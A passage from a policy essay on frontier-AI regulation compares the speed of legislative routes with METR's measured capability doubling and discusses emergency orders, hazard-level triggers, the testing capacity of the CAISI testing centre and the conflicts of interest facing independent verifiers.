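Civil-liberties groups take different positions depending on the kind of rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation backed Bernstein's lawsuit, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that the First Amendment protects expression made with AI. Both positions weigh against requiring a licence to publish code or weights. But Demand Progress Action, which campaigns against government surveillance, signed the letter asking for mandatory standards.

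Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the question of who would use them a practical one, because an official could use a safety power to punish a company over a political dispute. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and allowing a quick appeal to an independent body would make such misuse harder.

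### How long each route takes

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Dividing the length of a legal process by 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how much models would change before it ended:

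| Route | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter of June 2026 | About 90 minutes to comply | Less than 0.001 |
| Framework under the June executive order | 60 days | 0.5 |
| California SB 53, from introduction to effect | 12 months | 3.3 |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most of its measures | 18 months | 5.0 |
| New York RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | 22 months | 6.1 |
| British bill, since the 2024 announcement | More than 28 months, with no bill | At least 7.8 |
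| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement on general-purpose models | 63 months | 17.5 |

The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, that time horizon would double five times in the 18 months the SAFE AI Act sets for safety standards, reaching about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The standards would therefore arrive for a very different generation of models, although the bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately.

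The table overstates how much changed during the older processes, because progress used to be slower. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, there would be 9 doublings in the EU's 63 months. The EU also added its rules on general-purpose models partway through, as they were not in the Commission's April 2021 proposal. And a time horizon for software tasks is weak evidence of how quickly models are improving in other areas, such as laboratory biology.

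The 90 minutes are also misleading because Lutnick could act that fast only under an export law Congress had passed in 2018, and it is doubtful whether that law gave him the authority. A legislature that wants a quick response has to decide who may act, and on what evidence, before it knows which model will cause the problem.

### Rules that could work faster

One option is to let an agency update the details. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its compute threshold but never lower it, so they could not have kept efficiently trained new models covered by the law. Any change would also have had to wait at least 180 days (1.6 doublings) after publication.

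Congress would have to delegate such powers to agencies in clear words, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

Emergency orders are faster still, and aviation's process for reviewing them could be a model for AI. An airline or pilot who receives an emergency order from the Federal Aviation Administration has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days. A similar rule for AI would give a developer an outside opinion far sooner than the FRONTIER Act's internal hearing.

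An expiry date forces officials to look at the evidence again. Without one, an emergency measure can last a long time. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash in March 2019 and kept it grounded for 20 months. The aircraft needed extensive repairs, so ending the grounding automatically after 90 days would have been dangerous unless officials could renew the order. The FRONTIER Act allows renewal for that reason.

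Lawmakers can also agree in advance on what would trigger limits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Agencies would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents.

For example, a rule could apply whenever a model with its safeguards switched on takes over a specified type of test network. The developer would have 48 hours to limit that ability to verified customers, and could restore general access once the safeguards passed a second test. Nobody would need to pass a law or argue about the definition of "imminent" after the first test, and developers would know beforehand what to fix. The government would still need emergency orders for dangers that no test covers.

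### Who would do the testing?

All of these designs depend on people who can test a frontier model and explain the result to a judge. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has about 30 staff. Suppose testing each model takes five people 30 working days. At 220 working days a year, testing 30 models a year would take about 20 full-time staff, and testing 200 would take about 136. CAISI could barely manage 30 models a year if most of its staff did nothing else.

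More money would help CAISI, and the June draft would have given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is more than the $84 million a year that a properly equipped centre would cost, by one estimate. But even with the money, CAISI would need time to recruit testers. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000, well below what AI companies pay leading researchers, and staff who test for weapons risks may need months to get a security clearance. Congress could allow higher pay, as it already does for some financial regulators, and the Energy Department's national laboratories could lend people who already have clearances.

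The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would instead rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety work. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license them, and the largest developers would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

This would let the government draw on outside experts without employing them, but a company that chooses its own verifier may prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave many risky ones their top rating. The July bill addresses this conflict with rules on conflicts of interest and the power to revoke a licence. But it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits after a disaster, which gives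 them one less reason to be careful. An agency could reduce the conflict by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a fee on the industry. It would still need enough skilled staff to notice when a verifier had done a poor job.
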